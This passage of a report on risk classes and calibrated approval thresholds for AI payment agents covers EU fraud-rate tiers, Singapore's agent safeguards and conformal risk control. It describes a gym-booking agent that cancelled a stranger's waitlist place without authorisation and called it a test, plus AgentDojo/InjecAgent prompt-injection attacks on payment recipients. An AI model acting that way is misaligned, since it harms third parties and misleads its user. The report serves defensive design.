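Public comfort with agents also varies with the financial action. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* describes a survey of more than 4,000 US adults. About a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, but only 15% were comfortable with an agent applying for credit in their name. This order makes sense because people can usually move money back between their own accounts, though comfort doesn't measure risk.

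Putting too many actions in the strict classes is expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while the model's tokens made up 20% to 25%. Pan would decide when a person steps in based on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, so a large transfer to a new counterparty may need a person, while assembling documents may not.

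### Who assigns the class

The owner can write fixed rules, such as comparing account numbers with the supplier file. No wording in an email can change such a rule, but the rule fails on cases its author didn't foresee. The comparison wouldn't detect a request to pay the supplier through a web link, because the email contains no account number.

The maker of a tool can also rate its functions. The company that sells the payment software knows that "create user" is more dangerous than "show balance". It knows less about how each customer uses the software, and it has a reason to rate its functions as safe if it wants customers to automate more. Its ratings can become outdated when an update lets an existing function do more.

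A model can classify requests that nobody foresaw, but it has the same weaknesses as trust scores. If it classifies 2% of payments to changed accounts as payments to accounts on file, the ceiling does not apply to that 2%. A forger can then avoid review by writing an email that the model misclassifies.

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, combine fixed ratings with a model's judgement. Their proposal, from October 2025, deals with tasks that no existing rule covers. The organisation gives each tool *s* a risk score ρ(*s*). When an agent proposes a new task, a judge model writes a plan that lists the tools and permissions the task needs. It then calculates the risk *R* of the whole plan and estimates its own uncertainty *v*, from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest several ways to estimate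 *v*, including having the judge write several plans, or asking several judges, and measuring how much the plans differ. With θ for the two limits, the rule is

$$R=\max_{s\,\in\,\text{plan}}\rho(s),\qquad \text{send to a person if } R>\theta_R \ \text{ or }\ v>\theta_v .$$

They also allow a weighted sum for *R* but recommend the maximum as the simple, cautious choice. If neither value exceeds its limit, the system gives the agent a temporary credential that covers only what the plan lists.

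In one example, an agent plans to isolate a hacked database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5 and restoring the backup has a risk of 7.0, so *R* is 9.5. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75. The limits are 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty, so the task goes to a security analyst on both counts. Another agent plans to count the day's sales leads and post the number in a chat channel. That task has a risk of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so it goes ahead.

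The limit on *R* works like a trust ceiling. If the payments company gave "create user" a risk of 9, every request for access would go to a person, even if the judge were completely certain. Because *R* is a maximum, the agent can't lower it by adding harmless steps. The judge can't usefully hide a dangerous tool either, because any tool left out of the plan is also left out of the credential. Ordinary code should still calculate *R* from the finished plan, since a model could get the number wrong or follow instructions hidden in the request.

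Fleming and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave calibrating *v* to future work. Their two fixed limits also don't follow the cost rule, which accepts less uncertainty as the possible loss grows. A task with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 goes ahead, while one with a risk of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.61 goes to a person. Each tool also has a single risk score, so a function that sends transfers has the same score for $40 as for $10,000.

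Their suggestion to save time by storing approvals and reusing them for identical requests would be dangerous for payments, because an identical request may well be the same invoice submitted a second time.

### The gym-booking case

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book gym classes. The agent found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. The man then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class that week.

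According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent discovered that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It then cancelled the spot of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third. When the user asked it to put the other person back, it could not. The agent described the cancellation as a test of the software, according to The Indian Express's *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*.

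Nobody had assigned this action a risk class, so the agent in effect chose one by treating a change to a stranger's reservation as a harmless test. If classes had been based on the amount of money, the change would also have counted as harmless, because no money was involved. Rating the tool might not have helped either, because the risk depends on whose reservation it is, and the same function is harmless when members cancel their own bookings.

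The harm was small, since the stranger lost a place on a waiting list rather than a confirmed booking and could rejoin the list, presumably at the end. But the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, pointed out that the user hadn't explicitly approved the agent's method and that the agent couldn't reverse the result. All of these accounts rely on the ABC report.

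A payments agent could make a similar mistake. If a customer asks whether an order can ship sooner, the agent might cancel someone else's order to free the stock. If the owner asks whether the agent can add users, it might add one to find out. The company should therefore put a test on live records in the same risk class as the real action.

The gym also had a rule about advance bookings that its software didn't enforce. A commentary in SC Media compares this to a brokerage that displays an order limit but doesn't make its server reject larger orders. It cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 evaluation runs. The payments company should therefore set its limits at the bank or in the payment software, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the agent following them.

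### Limits on totals

The table of classes makes no exception for small payments to new accounts, although the cost rule would allow one. With an error floor of 0.5%, a $500 transfer has an expected loss of $2.50, which is less than the $4 cost of a review, so it could be released without review if it had a good score. But a thief who wants $10,000 could then avoid the review that a single invoice would trigger by sending twenty invoices for $500 each.

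The cost rule fails here because it treats the twenty payments as separate decisions. Their combined expected loss is $50, the same as the single payment's, and one phone call about the new account would check them all.

Splitting also works in the classes that a high score can release. For example, 250 false refunds of $40 also add up to $10,000. The company therefore needs *cumulative limits*, which cap the total that can go out without review. If a payment of amount *a* belongs to several groups *g*, such as all payments on one day, to one recipient or by one agent, it can go out without review only if

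$$a+\sum_{i\in g}a_i\le B_g\quad\text{for every group } g,$$

where *a* with an index stands for the earlier unreviewed payments in the group, and *B* is the group's limit.

Suppose the company did allow unreviewed transfers of up to $500 to new accounts, and a thief's twenty invoices all got high scores. The table shows how much he would get in a month if nobody noticed, and how that amount changes as the company adds limits.

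| Limits in force | All to one account | Each to a different account |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | $10,000 in one day | $10,000 in one day |
| Also $1,000 per day | $10,000 in ten days | $10,000 in ten days |
| Also $1,500 per recipient per month | $1,500 in two days | $10,000 in ten days |
| Also $5,000 per agent per month | $1,500 in two days | $5,000 in five days |

The daily limit gives the owner nine more days to notice the theft, but it doesn't reduce the loss by itself. The recipient limit works well until the thief opens more accounts. The agent limit still applies then, but if the company runs three agents with separate limits, he can get $15,000 by sending more invoices. The company also needs a limit for all its agents together.

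Legitimate payments count towards the same limits. The company's 198 refunds a month come to $7,920, so a $5,000 monthly limit on all the agent's payments would send the last third of the refunds to review. Refunds therefore need a separate limit. They average about $360 per working day, so a limit of $1,000 a day would leave room for busy days.

A patient thief can also get around a calendar limit by waiting for the next day or month. EU law avoids this for small payments by counting from the last strong authentication. Under the European Commission's regulation, a provider may skip the check for an online payment of up to €30 if the previous payments since the last check total no more than €100, or if there were no more than five of them. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment, €150 in total and five payments. Only a successful check resets these counts. The payments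 company could likewise reset a supplier's total only after someone has called the supplier.

### The EU's fraud-rate tiers

For larger online payments, EU law lets a payment provider skip strong authentication if the amount is within a fixed limit, the provider's measured fraud rate is low enough for that limit, and a real-time check finds no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or a known fraud pattern. The provider must also combine facts about the payer and the payment into a risk score for each transaction. The table shows the highest fraud rate allowed for each limit, from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017).

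| Highest amount without strong authentication | Highest fraud rate, card payments | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

So a provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can skip the check for card payments of up to €250. If its rate rises to 0.10%, the limit falls to €100. A provider can raise its limit only by lowering its measured fraud rate, and the exemption never applies above €500, however good the provider's record or the payment's score.

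The tiers roughly follow the cost rule. Multiplying each tier's maximum amount by its fraud rate gives an expected loss of 5 to 15 cents for card payments and 1.5 to 2.5 cents for transfers. A provider that wants to skip the check on larger payments has to show a lower fraud rate.

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent or unauthorised online payments divided by the value of all online payments of the same type, over 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the provider later recovered the money. Providers that use the exemption must have their method and fraud rates audited every year. An outside auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that. If a rate goes over its limit, the provider must report it immediately. If the rate stays over the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider loses the exemption for that tier until the rate has been within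 the limit for one quarter.

This standard is hard for a small company to meet. After a single €10,000 fraud, a provider stays within the 0.015% limit for transfers only if it handles about €67 million of transfers in the same 90 days. Unlike large banks, the payments company doesn't handle enough payments for its measured fraud rate to be meaningful.

The fraud rate also combines payments that went through strong authentication with those that skipped it. Suppose 90% of a provider's card payments by value are authenticated this way and have a fraud rate of 0.005%, while the other 10% skip authentication and have a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is 0.0545%, so the provider may skip authentication for payments of up to €250, although fraud is 100 times as common among the payments that skip it. The regulation requires providers to record fraud separately for each exemption, but the limit depends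 on the overall rate. If the payments company copied this system, it should base its limits on the error rate among unreviewed payments.

Two quarters is also a long time to keep an exemption that the evidence no longer supports, since a gang that found a weakness in the payments agent could empty the account in a day.

Strong authentication also serves a different purpose from the reviews in the payments example. It makes it more likely that the real account holder is paying, but the owner could pass every check and still pay a forged invoice. It does tie her approval to a specific amount and payee. The payment provider has to show her both, and the code that confirms the payment becomes invalid if either changes. Tsipursky's proposal for agents, described earlier, extends this idea to other terms and adds a time limit.

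The Commission has amended the regulation since 2017, but the consolidated text of September 2023 keeps the original rules for this exemption. A review clause, reproduced by Better Regulation, required the European Banking Authority to review the fraud rates by March 2021 and propose new ones if appropriate. The consolidated text has no legal effect, so anyone applying the table should compare it with the current Annex in the EU's Official Journal.

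### Singapore's guidelines and checkpoint framework

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, institutions should meet some of the expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028.

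The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (2025) consultation draft based risk ratings on impact, complexity and reliance on the AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* lists the consequences of poor performance and the system's autonomy among the factors in the final version. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, but AI that helps decide on credit or insurance needs stricter controls.

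These examples are uses of AI, not single actions. The payments agent might count as one use, although it does everything from looking up invoices to adding users. If the company rated the agent by its most dangerous action, every $40 refund would get strict controls, but if it used the typical action, account access would get weak ones. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents is needed.

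A separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), does assess each proposed action individually. MAS published it in July 2026 with banks and technology companies. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the system first checks that the agent is on a register. It then compares the proposed action with the institution's own rules, chooses one of four outcomes, and records the decision in a log that reveals any tampering. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which Fintech News Singapore explains as letting the action proceed but flagging it for monitoring.

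The payments company's decision rule has no option to observe. Observing could suit refunds, because the owner could review the flagged ones on Friday and stop a pattern before it grew expensive. It would do little for a $10,000 payment to a new account, because flagging the payment doesn't recover the money.

Institutions can use SAFR by having the agent record each action before taking it, or by having a gateway intercept the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway seems safer for the payments company because it works from the instruction to the bank rather than the agent's description of it.

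SAFR lets each institution set its own rules and risk limits, and adoption is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and doesn't indicate what future rules will be. Companies including Visa, Mastercard and OCBC, a Singaporean bank, contributed examples of SAFR's use.

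### Card networks, banks and AI developers

Card networks have begun to set conditions for agents that pay by card. Mondaq reports that Visa requires companies offering such agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance, but Mondaq gives details only for Visa.

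According to Mondaq, Visa's controls follow the scope each user sets, so a vague instruction gives little protection. If the owner tells her agent to "pay our suppliers", paying a forged invoice falls within that instruction. Mondaq recommends that providers define the transaction type, amount, merchants and timing in advance, and ask for confirmation when the merchant, amount or payment method is unusual. These are a law firm's suggestions, not network rules, but they are close to the criteria for the six classes.

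Some banks have gone further and restricted AI agents' access to client accounts. In October 2026, The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* relayed a Financial Times report that Citigroup and Bank of America had done so for tools including Meta's Muse, a personal assistant that can manage spending. Danny Lohrfink, co-founder of the financial software company Wealth.com, supports human approval for transfers because nobody can undo a wire transfer.

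Lohrfink also mentions that banks may have another motive for the restrictions, since they earn money on cash that customers leave in low-interest accounts, and an agent could easily move it to wherever it earns the most. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence of how risky agents are. The payments company should still ask its bank what an agent may do before it designs any risk classes, because the bank's limit applies whatever the company's own rules allow.

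According to SC Media, Anthropic's framework for trustworthy agents sorts actions into those that are always allowed, those that need approval, and those that the system blocks. OpenAI's guidance on prompt injection recommends limiting the damage that a successful manipulation can do. SC Media concludes that some actions need a person's approval no matter how confidently the agent requests them, which is the idea behind a trust ceiling.

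Anthropic's three categories do not specify where a particular payment belongs. A company that put "send payment" under "always allowed" because most of its payments are small would also have allowed the $10,000 transfer to a new account. The company also cannot assume that a model developer's safeguards apply in every program that uses the model. The gym agent ran on Claude, but through OpenClaw, and no approval step stopped it from cancelling a stranger's place.

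## Calibrating thresholds and ceilings for each class of action

A high score can release an action in three of the six classes, so each of those classes needs a threshold. The cost rule gives a threshold, such as 0.90 for a $40 refund, but it works only if the score is calibrated. Raising the threshold on a raw score can have little effect on the error rate. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models rate how well they knew the facts a question required, and let them answer only if the average rating reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, 11.5% of the answers were wrong. The error rate fell only to 11.2% at 0.80 and 10.3% at 0.90. Şenol treats the threshold as a setting to adjust, not as a calibrated probability.

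The company can instead start with a *risk budget*, the highest error rate it will accept for a class of actions. It collects a *calibration set* of past cases with known outcomes, then looks for the threshold that would have kept the error rate on those cases within the budget. For this to work, the score only has to rank cases reasonably well.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple version of this search that comes with a guarantee. Suppose there are *n* past cases, and *k*(*t*) of them were wrong and scored at least *t*, so a threshold of *t* would have released them. With α for the risk budget, the company picks the lowest *t* for which

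$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

Suppose the company has 19 past refunds and a budget of 10%, which is the cost rule's limit for a $40 refund. Four of the 19 were wrong, and they scored 0.94, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.50.

| Threshold | Refunds released | Wrong among them | (Wrong + 1) / 20 | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 0 | 5% | Yes |
| 0.94 | 7 | 1 | 10% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 11 | 1 | 10% | Yes |
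| 0.86 | 13 | 1 | 10% | Yes |
| 0.84 | 14 | 2 | 15% | No |
| 0.70 | 17 | 3 | 20% | No |

The loosest threshold that passes is 0.86, so the company pays new refunds that score at least 0.86 and reviews the rest.

The extra 1 stands for the next refund, whose outcome nobody knows yet. If the company did know it, it could set the threshold so that at most 10% of all 20 refunds were both released and wrong. The new refund is equally likely to be any of the 20, provided it resembles the old ones, so its chance of being a released error would be at most 10%. Since the company doesn't know the outcome, it assumes the worst and counts the new refund as an error. That can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never releases more errors. Therefore

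$$\Pr(\text{the new case is released and wrong})\le\alpha .$$

This probability is an average over many possible calibration sets. A company with a lucky set of 19 refunds will choose a threshold that is too loose. Across fresh sets of 19, the true rate could be above 10% for up to 42% of the sets, and above 20% for up to 8%. Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests show the same kind of spread. In one, a model marked growths in medical images, and the limit for missed pixels was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so nearly half the splits probably came out above 10%.

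The proof also assumes that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order, a property called *exchangeability*. Refunds from ordinary customers may roughly meet this assumption, but the first email from a new gang doesn't.

Another limitation is that the budget covers all refunds in the class, including those the owner reviews. If a threshold releases only a quarter of them, a 10% budget would allow 40% of the released refunds to be wrong. The cost rule concerns the error rate among released refunds, so the company would rather control that rate, but it can't just change the denominator, because the rate can rise when the threshold is raised. In the table, one of 11 released refunds was wrong at a threshold of 0.90 (9%), but one of seven was wrong at 0.94 (14%). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can exceed the budget by almost any amount if a stricter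 setting can increase the loss.

Later work tries to relax this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the procedure to be stable, which roughly means that leaving out one case hardly changes the result. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted answers, but its theory applies to very large calibration sets, which a small company doesn't have.

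### Learn-then-Test and false-discovery control

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test, which works for the error rate among released cases. The company supposes that this rate is above the budget and calculates how likely it would then be to see as few errors as it saw. If the chance is at most 5%, the threshold passes. The company tests the strictest threshold first, moves to looser ones and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't have to correct for running many tests. The last threshold to pass keeps to the budget with 95% probability. With the 400 past requests from the earlier risk–coverage table and a budget of 10%, a threshold of 0.90 passes, because 18 or fewer errors in 300 would be about 1% likely. A threshold of 0.80 fails, because 28 or fewer errors in 350 would be about 12% likely. Conformal risk control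 would go down to 0.70, where (37 + 1)/401 is 9.5%. The stronger guarantee sends a quarter of the requests to the owner instead of 5%. With just 19 refunds, no threshold could pass, even if all 19 had been right.

The false discovery rate also concerns accepted outputs and is the average share of errors among them, so any one batch can do worse. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) controls this rate by comparing each new output with the calibration set and accepting those that look clearly better than the known failures. *COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, computes one threshold in advance. It chooses the loosest threshold that keeps an upper confidence limit for the error rate among accepted answers within the budget, which gives a guarantee much like that of Learn-then-Test. With a 15% budget on a set of common-sense questions, *COIN* kept 85% of one model's right answers, 36 percentage points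 more than *Conformal Alignment*. When only a tenth of the data was used for calibration, the error rate was 13.1%, still below 15%. However, a 15% error budget is 375 times the budget for an unrecoverable $10,000 payment.

### How one overall budget hides failures

All these methods control an average over the calibration set, and that average can hide the dangerous cases when the set mixes different kinds. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem within single actions. A transfer has several fields, such as the recipient's account, the amount and a message. Text from an email may reasonably influence the message, but it should never decide the account. The researchers therefore sort fields into roles, including recipients (which they call "targets"), credentials, commands and ordinary content. A field counts as an error if untrusted text changed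 it against the user's wishes and the system let the change through.

With *p* for a role's share of all fields and *V* for its error rate, an overall budget α guarantees only that

$$\sum_r p_rV_r\le\alpha,\quad\text{and so}\quad V_r\le\frac{\alpha}{p_r}\ \text{for each role } r .$$

Recipients made up about 12% of the fields in the study, so 10,000 fields would include about 1,200 recipients. An overall error budget of 1% allows 100 errors across those 10,000 fields. If all 100 are wrong recipients, 8.3% of the recipients are wrong and the system is still within its budget. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% on recipients would require an overall budget of 0.12%, which would also block many harmless fields. A system that tracks only the total error rate can't avoid this, because it counts a garbled message and a stolen payment equally.

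The effect is even stronger for the payments company, where two of the 200 monthly requests are payments to changed bank accounts. The company would still meet an overall budget of 1% if both payments went to a thief every month.

The remedy is to apply the formula for conformal risk control to each role separately, with its own cases, threshold and budget:

$$\frac{k_r(t)+1}{n_r+1}\le\alpha_r .$$

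The study's score measures suspicion, so a low value is good. It compares how closely a field resembles the untrusted text with how closely it resembles the user's instructions. An account number that appears only in a supplier's email would get a high value.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Qwen2.5-7B. The runs came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, chat and travel tasks in which some texts contain hidden malicious instructions. In one split of the GPT-4o data, 10.5% of recipient fields were wrong under an overall budget of 10%, and none were wrong under a separate budget for recipients. The difference was smaller in another analysis, where an average of 5.0% were wrong under the overall budget across 20 splits. Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second benchmark, InjecAgent,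 with GPT-4o-mini only. The overall error rate was 2.9%, well within the 10% budget, but the attack succeeded on every recipient field it targeted.

The separate budgets greatly reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. With a 1% budget for recipients, the error rate was between 0% and 0.3% for all six models, but the agents completed only 9% to 15% of their tasks, compared with about 35% on average without any defence. These results also relied on a score calculated using the attacker's instructions, which a company wouldn't have. The next table shows the averages with a score that companies could use.

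| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if the system rejects suspicious calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | Legitimate fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate budget for each role | 0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

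Restoring a trusted value saves much of the lost work. The payments company could do this by replacing the account number in an email with the one on file. If the supplier has really changed banks, the payment goes to the old account, which causes a delay but doesn't pay a thief.

Most of the extra safety came from separating the roles, not from the conformal formula. Rahman and colleagues froze the thresholds and tested them on eight combinations of new attacks and models, with a budget of 2%. Separate thresholds stayed within the budget every time, whether they were set with or without the formula, while single thresholds stayed within it only 58% to 66% of the time. When the researchers recalibrated the separate thresholds on the new data, those set with the formula stayed within the budget 97.5% of the time and the others 89.4%. A company that can't manage the statistics would still gain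 a lot by keeping separate records for each class.

The study is less informative about ordinary business, because attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the recipient fields. The error rate for a role is the share of its fields that attackers target, multiplied by the share of those attacks that get through. If only 2% of requests to pay a changed account are forged, the company could stay within a 2% error budget even if it paid all of them. It can avoid this by calibrating on forgeries alone, which limits the share of forgeries it misses, however common they are.

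The guarantee also covers only the values in the fields, so it doesn't apply if an agent chooses the wrong tool, skips a step or does things in the wrong order. Because the researchers replayed old runs, they couldn't see how an agent would react to a blocked call. It might find a sensible alternative or a way around the block.

### The smallest budget a record can support

Even if no past case was wrong, the left side of the formula is 1/(*n* + 1), so a company can't certify a budget smaller than that. A budget of 1% therefore requires at least 99 examples. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 recipient fields per model for calibration, so the smallest possible budget was 0.7% or less for every model. Credentials were much rarer, with between 0 and 22 examples per split, and the smallest possible budget was 4.3% with 22 examples and 100% with none.

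Rahman and colleagues therefore grouped credentials with recipients and commands. The group was large enough for a 1% budget, and they observed no credential errors. But grouping brings back the original problem, because if credentials were 5% of the group, a 1% budget for the group would allow 20% of credentials to be wrong. So they claim no certificate for credentials alone. They would have needed about 300 credential fields for a 1% limit with 95% confidence, but all six models together supplied about 91.

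The payments company has the same difficulty with its most dangerous requests. The table shows how many cases the company would need for each budget if none of them contained an error.

| Action | Risk budget | Cases for conformal risk control | Cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund | 10% | 9 | 29 |
| $10,000 to a known account | 0.51% | 196 | 590 |
| $10,000 to a new account, 61% recovered | 0.10% | 974 | 2,900 |
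| $10,000 to a new account, nothing recovered | 0.04% | 2,499 | 7,500 |

The last column is the zero-failure bound from the discussion of ceilings. It requires three times as many cases because it gives a stronger guarantee. With 2,499 clean cases, the average error rate over many calibration sets is at most 0.04%, but the true rate could be higher than that for up to 37% of the sets, and higher than 0.12% for up to 5%. With 7,500 clean cases, the chance that the true rate is above 0.04% is at most 5%. An insurer that covers thousands of small companies could reasonably use 2,499 cases, since its losses average out. The owner has only one company, so she should prefer 7,500.

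More data doesn't always solve the problem. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that certification is sometimes impossible and derives a minimum share of cases a system must decline. For example, if a checker gives forged and genuine emails the same scores, no threshold can separate them, however many past emails the company has.

### Setting the numbers for one class

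These calculations matter most for payments to accounts on file, because the earlier estimates put that class almost exactly at the break-even point. The company starts with its $788 estimate of the loss from a wrong payment, which gives the risk budget of 0.51%.

The $788 assumes that only 6% of errors are frauds. A company that doesn't trust this mix can count dollars instead of errors. With *L* for the loss that each past case would have caused at threshold *t*, and *B* for the largest possible loss, the rule becomes

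$$\frac{\sum_i L_i(t)+B}{n+1}\le\$4 .$$

Here *B* is $10,000, so the company needs at least 2,499 cases instead of 196. The figure of 196 is only as reliable as the estimate of how often errors are frauds.

Next, the company collects its cases. At 25 such payments a month, 196 would take eight months and 590 about two years. It should leave out cases it has already used to train the checker or correct its scores. It should also allow time for mistakes to appear, because a duplicate payment may not be noticed until the supplier's next statement. Cases that depend on each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Rahman and colleagues suggest using only one field of each role from each task, and the company could similarly count a series of invoices from one email exchange as a single case.

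Suppose it ends up with 800 past payments.

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | (Wrong + 1) / 801 | Upper limit for the error rate among released payments, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 600 | 0 | 0.12% | 0.50% |
| 0.995 | 700 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.68% |
| 0.99 | 750 | 3 | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| 0.98 | 780 | 6 | 0.87% | 1.5% |

Conformal risk control would allow a threshold of 0.99, while Learn-then-Test would allow nothing below 0.999. The cost rule favours 0.999 here. Lowering the threshold to 0.99 releases another 150 payments and saves $600 in reviews, but three of those payments were wrong, at an expected cost of $2,364. Conformal risk control would still allow 0.99 because the 600 safe payments left enough room in the budget for these errors.

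The company then sets the ceiling. The record supports an error rate of at most 0.50%, so the ceiling is 0.995. The threshold of 0.999 is now a cut-off on the raw score and doesn't mean that 99.9% of the payments above it are right, so the company has to compare the ceiling, not the threshold, with the confidence of 0.9949 that the cost rule requires. The ceiling is just above that, so payments that score at least 0.999 can go out without review.

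One error among the 600 would have raised the upper limit to 0.79% and lowered the ceiling to 0.992, so every payment in the class would have needed a review. The calculation also doesn't account for the chance that the method is flawed. A cautious owner would keep reviewing these payments until she had perhaps 1,000 clean ones, which would lower the upper limit to 0.30%.

After that, the company has to monitor the results. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a running check for models that keep changing. It keeps a tally that rises by 1 − α for each wrong action executed and falls by α for each right one, where α is the error budget. The tally stays at or below zero as long as the error rate is within the budget. With a budget of 0.51%, it takes 196 right payments to offset one wrong one. The guarantee allows the error rate to exceed the budget by a margin that shrinks with the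 square root of the number of actions, so it offers a small company little protection in the first years. It also assumes that a verifier checks each action immediately, but the company may learn about a fraud weeks later. The cumulative limits described earlier restrict the damage in the meantime.

### When to raise a ceiling

Only new evidence about a class should raise its ceiling. A good record in another class doesn't count, and neither do higher scores from a new model.

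The owner should also decide in advance when she will check the record and what results she needs to raise the ceiling. If she checks every month and raises it as soon as the numbers pass, each check is another chance to pass by luck. A test with a 5% chance of passing wrongly has up to a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts. Testing several classes at once creates the same problem. Rahman and colleagues divide the total 5% equally among their groups, so with three classes each test may have only a 1.7% chance of error.

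Collecting enough cases for payments to changed accounts would take more than a century, but the company can reduce the loss from each error. Suppose its bank agrees to hold the first payment to any new account for a few days, and the supplier's confirmation arrives within that time. If the company can then recover all but $100 of a wrong payment, the budget rises from 0.04% to 4%. The company would need 24 clean cases for conformal risk control, which would take a year to collect, or 74 for 95% confidence, which would take about three. A new source of evidence could also help, such as a bank service that checks whether the name on the new account matches the supplier's. The company would then need new records, because the old ones come from a checker without that information.

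Lowering a ceiling should be much easier than raising it. If one forged payment gets through, the owner can send the whole class to review the same day and do the calculations afterwards. If the calculations show that the review was unnecessary, it will have cost a few phone calls at $4 each.

### When the old record no longer applies

A new model version can give the same request a different score, so the old threshold is no longer justified. The company can compute a new one without waiting for new cases by running the new version on old requests and using those scores. This works for yes-or-no checks because the right answer, such as whether last year's invoice was forged, doesn't depend on the model. If the new version also proposes different actions, somebody has to judge them, because the recorded outcomes only cover what the old version did.

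The company can also correct for some changes in the mix of requests. Suppose foreign invoices made up 10% of past payments and now make up 30%. The company can give each old foreign invoice a weight of 3 and each domestic one a weight of 7/9, so that the calibration set matches the new mix. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a weighted version of conformal risk control keeps its guarantee after such a change, as long as an invoice of a given kind is as likely to be wrong as before.

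A new kind of fraud breaks that condition. Rahman and colleagues give a limit for the damage:

$$\text{new error rate}\le\alpha+\text{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old cases *P* and the new cases *Q* give to any event. If 1% of next year's payments are frauds of a kind that the company has never seen, and nothing else changes, this distance is 1%. The limit for the error rate then triples, from 0.51% to 1.51%. The formula can't serve as a warning system, though, because the company would have to know how common the new fraud is before it could calculate the distance.

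In one test, Rahman and colleagues removed the attacker's exact wording from the text that the detector compared with each field. A single threshold set on ordinary attacks then let through 4.8% of wrong recipients on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating separately for each role reduced the rate to 0.04%, but the system then blocked or changed 84% of the legitimate fields. Recalibration could restore the guarantee, but it couldn't improve the detector's ability to identify wrong values. A payments company using such a system would have to review nearly everything, and would need to improve the detector more than the threshold.

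The company's own reviews can also distort the record. When the owner refuses a suspicious payment, she often doesn't learn whether the request was genuine. Suppose the agent handles 100 requests and correctly releases 90. The owner refuses the other ten without calling to check them, and four of those were forged. If the company leaves the ten out of its calibration set, it has 90 cases without an error, and the formula gives 1/91, or 1.1%, at any threshold. With the true outcomes included, releasing everything would give (4 + 1)/101, or 5.0%. The incomplete record would therefore support a much looser threshold, which would let similar forgeries through.

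Counting every unknown case as an error avoids this, but gives an error rate of 10.9% and may keep the threshold stricter than necessary. Finding out what happened is usually better. Calling the supplier after a refusal costs another $4 and adds a known outcome in the part of the scale where the company has the fewest.

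## What happens to actions above the ceiling

Some actions, such as a $10,000 payment to a changed bank account, need more confidence than their trust ceiling allows. The company can still carry them out if it gets evidence that the models lacked, or if it reduces the harm a mistake would cause.

### Six ways to handle the action

The simplest option is human approval. The owner may have information that no model was given, for example that the supplier's bookkeeper told her last week about a new bank. She can also authorise the request for account access under the company's rules, which the models can't do even if they all agree. But she has to do more than reread the supplier's email.

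Calling the supplier on a number already on file adds evidence that the forger doesn't control. The owner should ask the supplier to read out the account number, because a busy clerk may say yes to any number the owner reads out. The call fails if someone at the supplier is part of the fraud, or if an intruder has changed the phone number on file.

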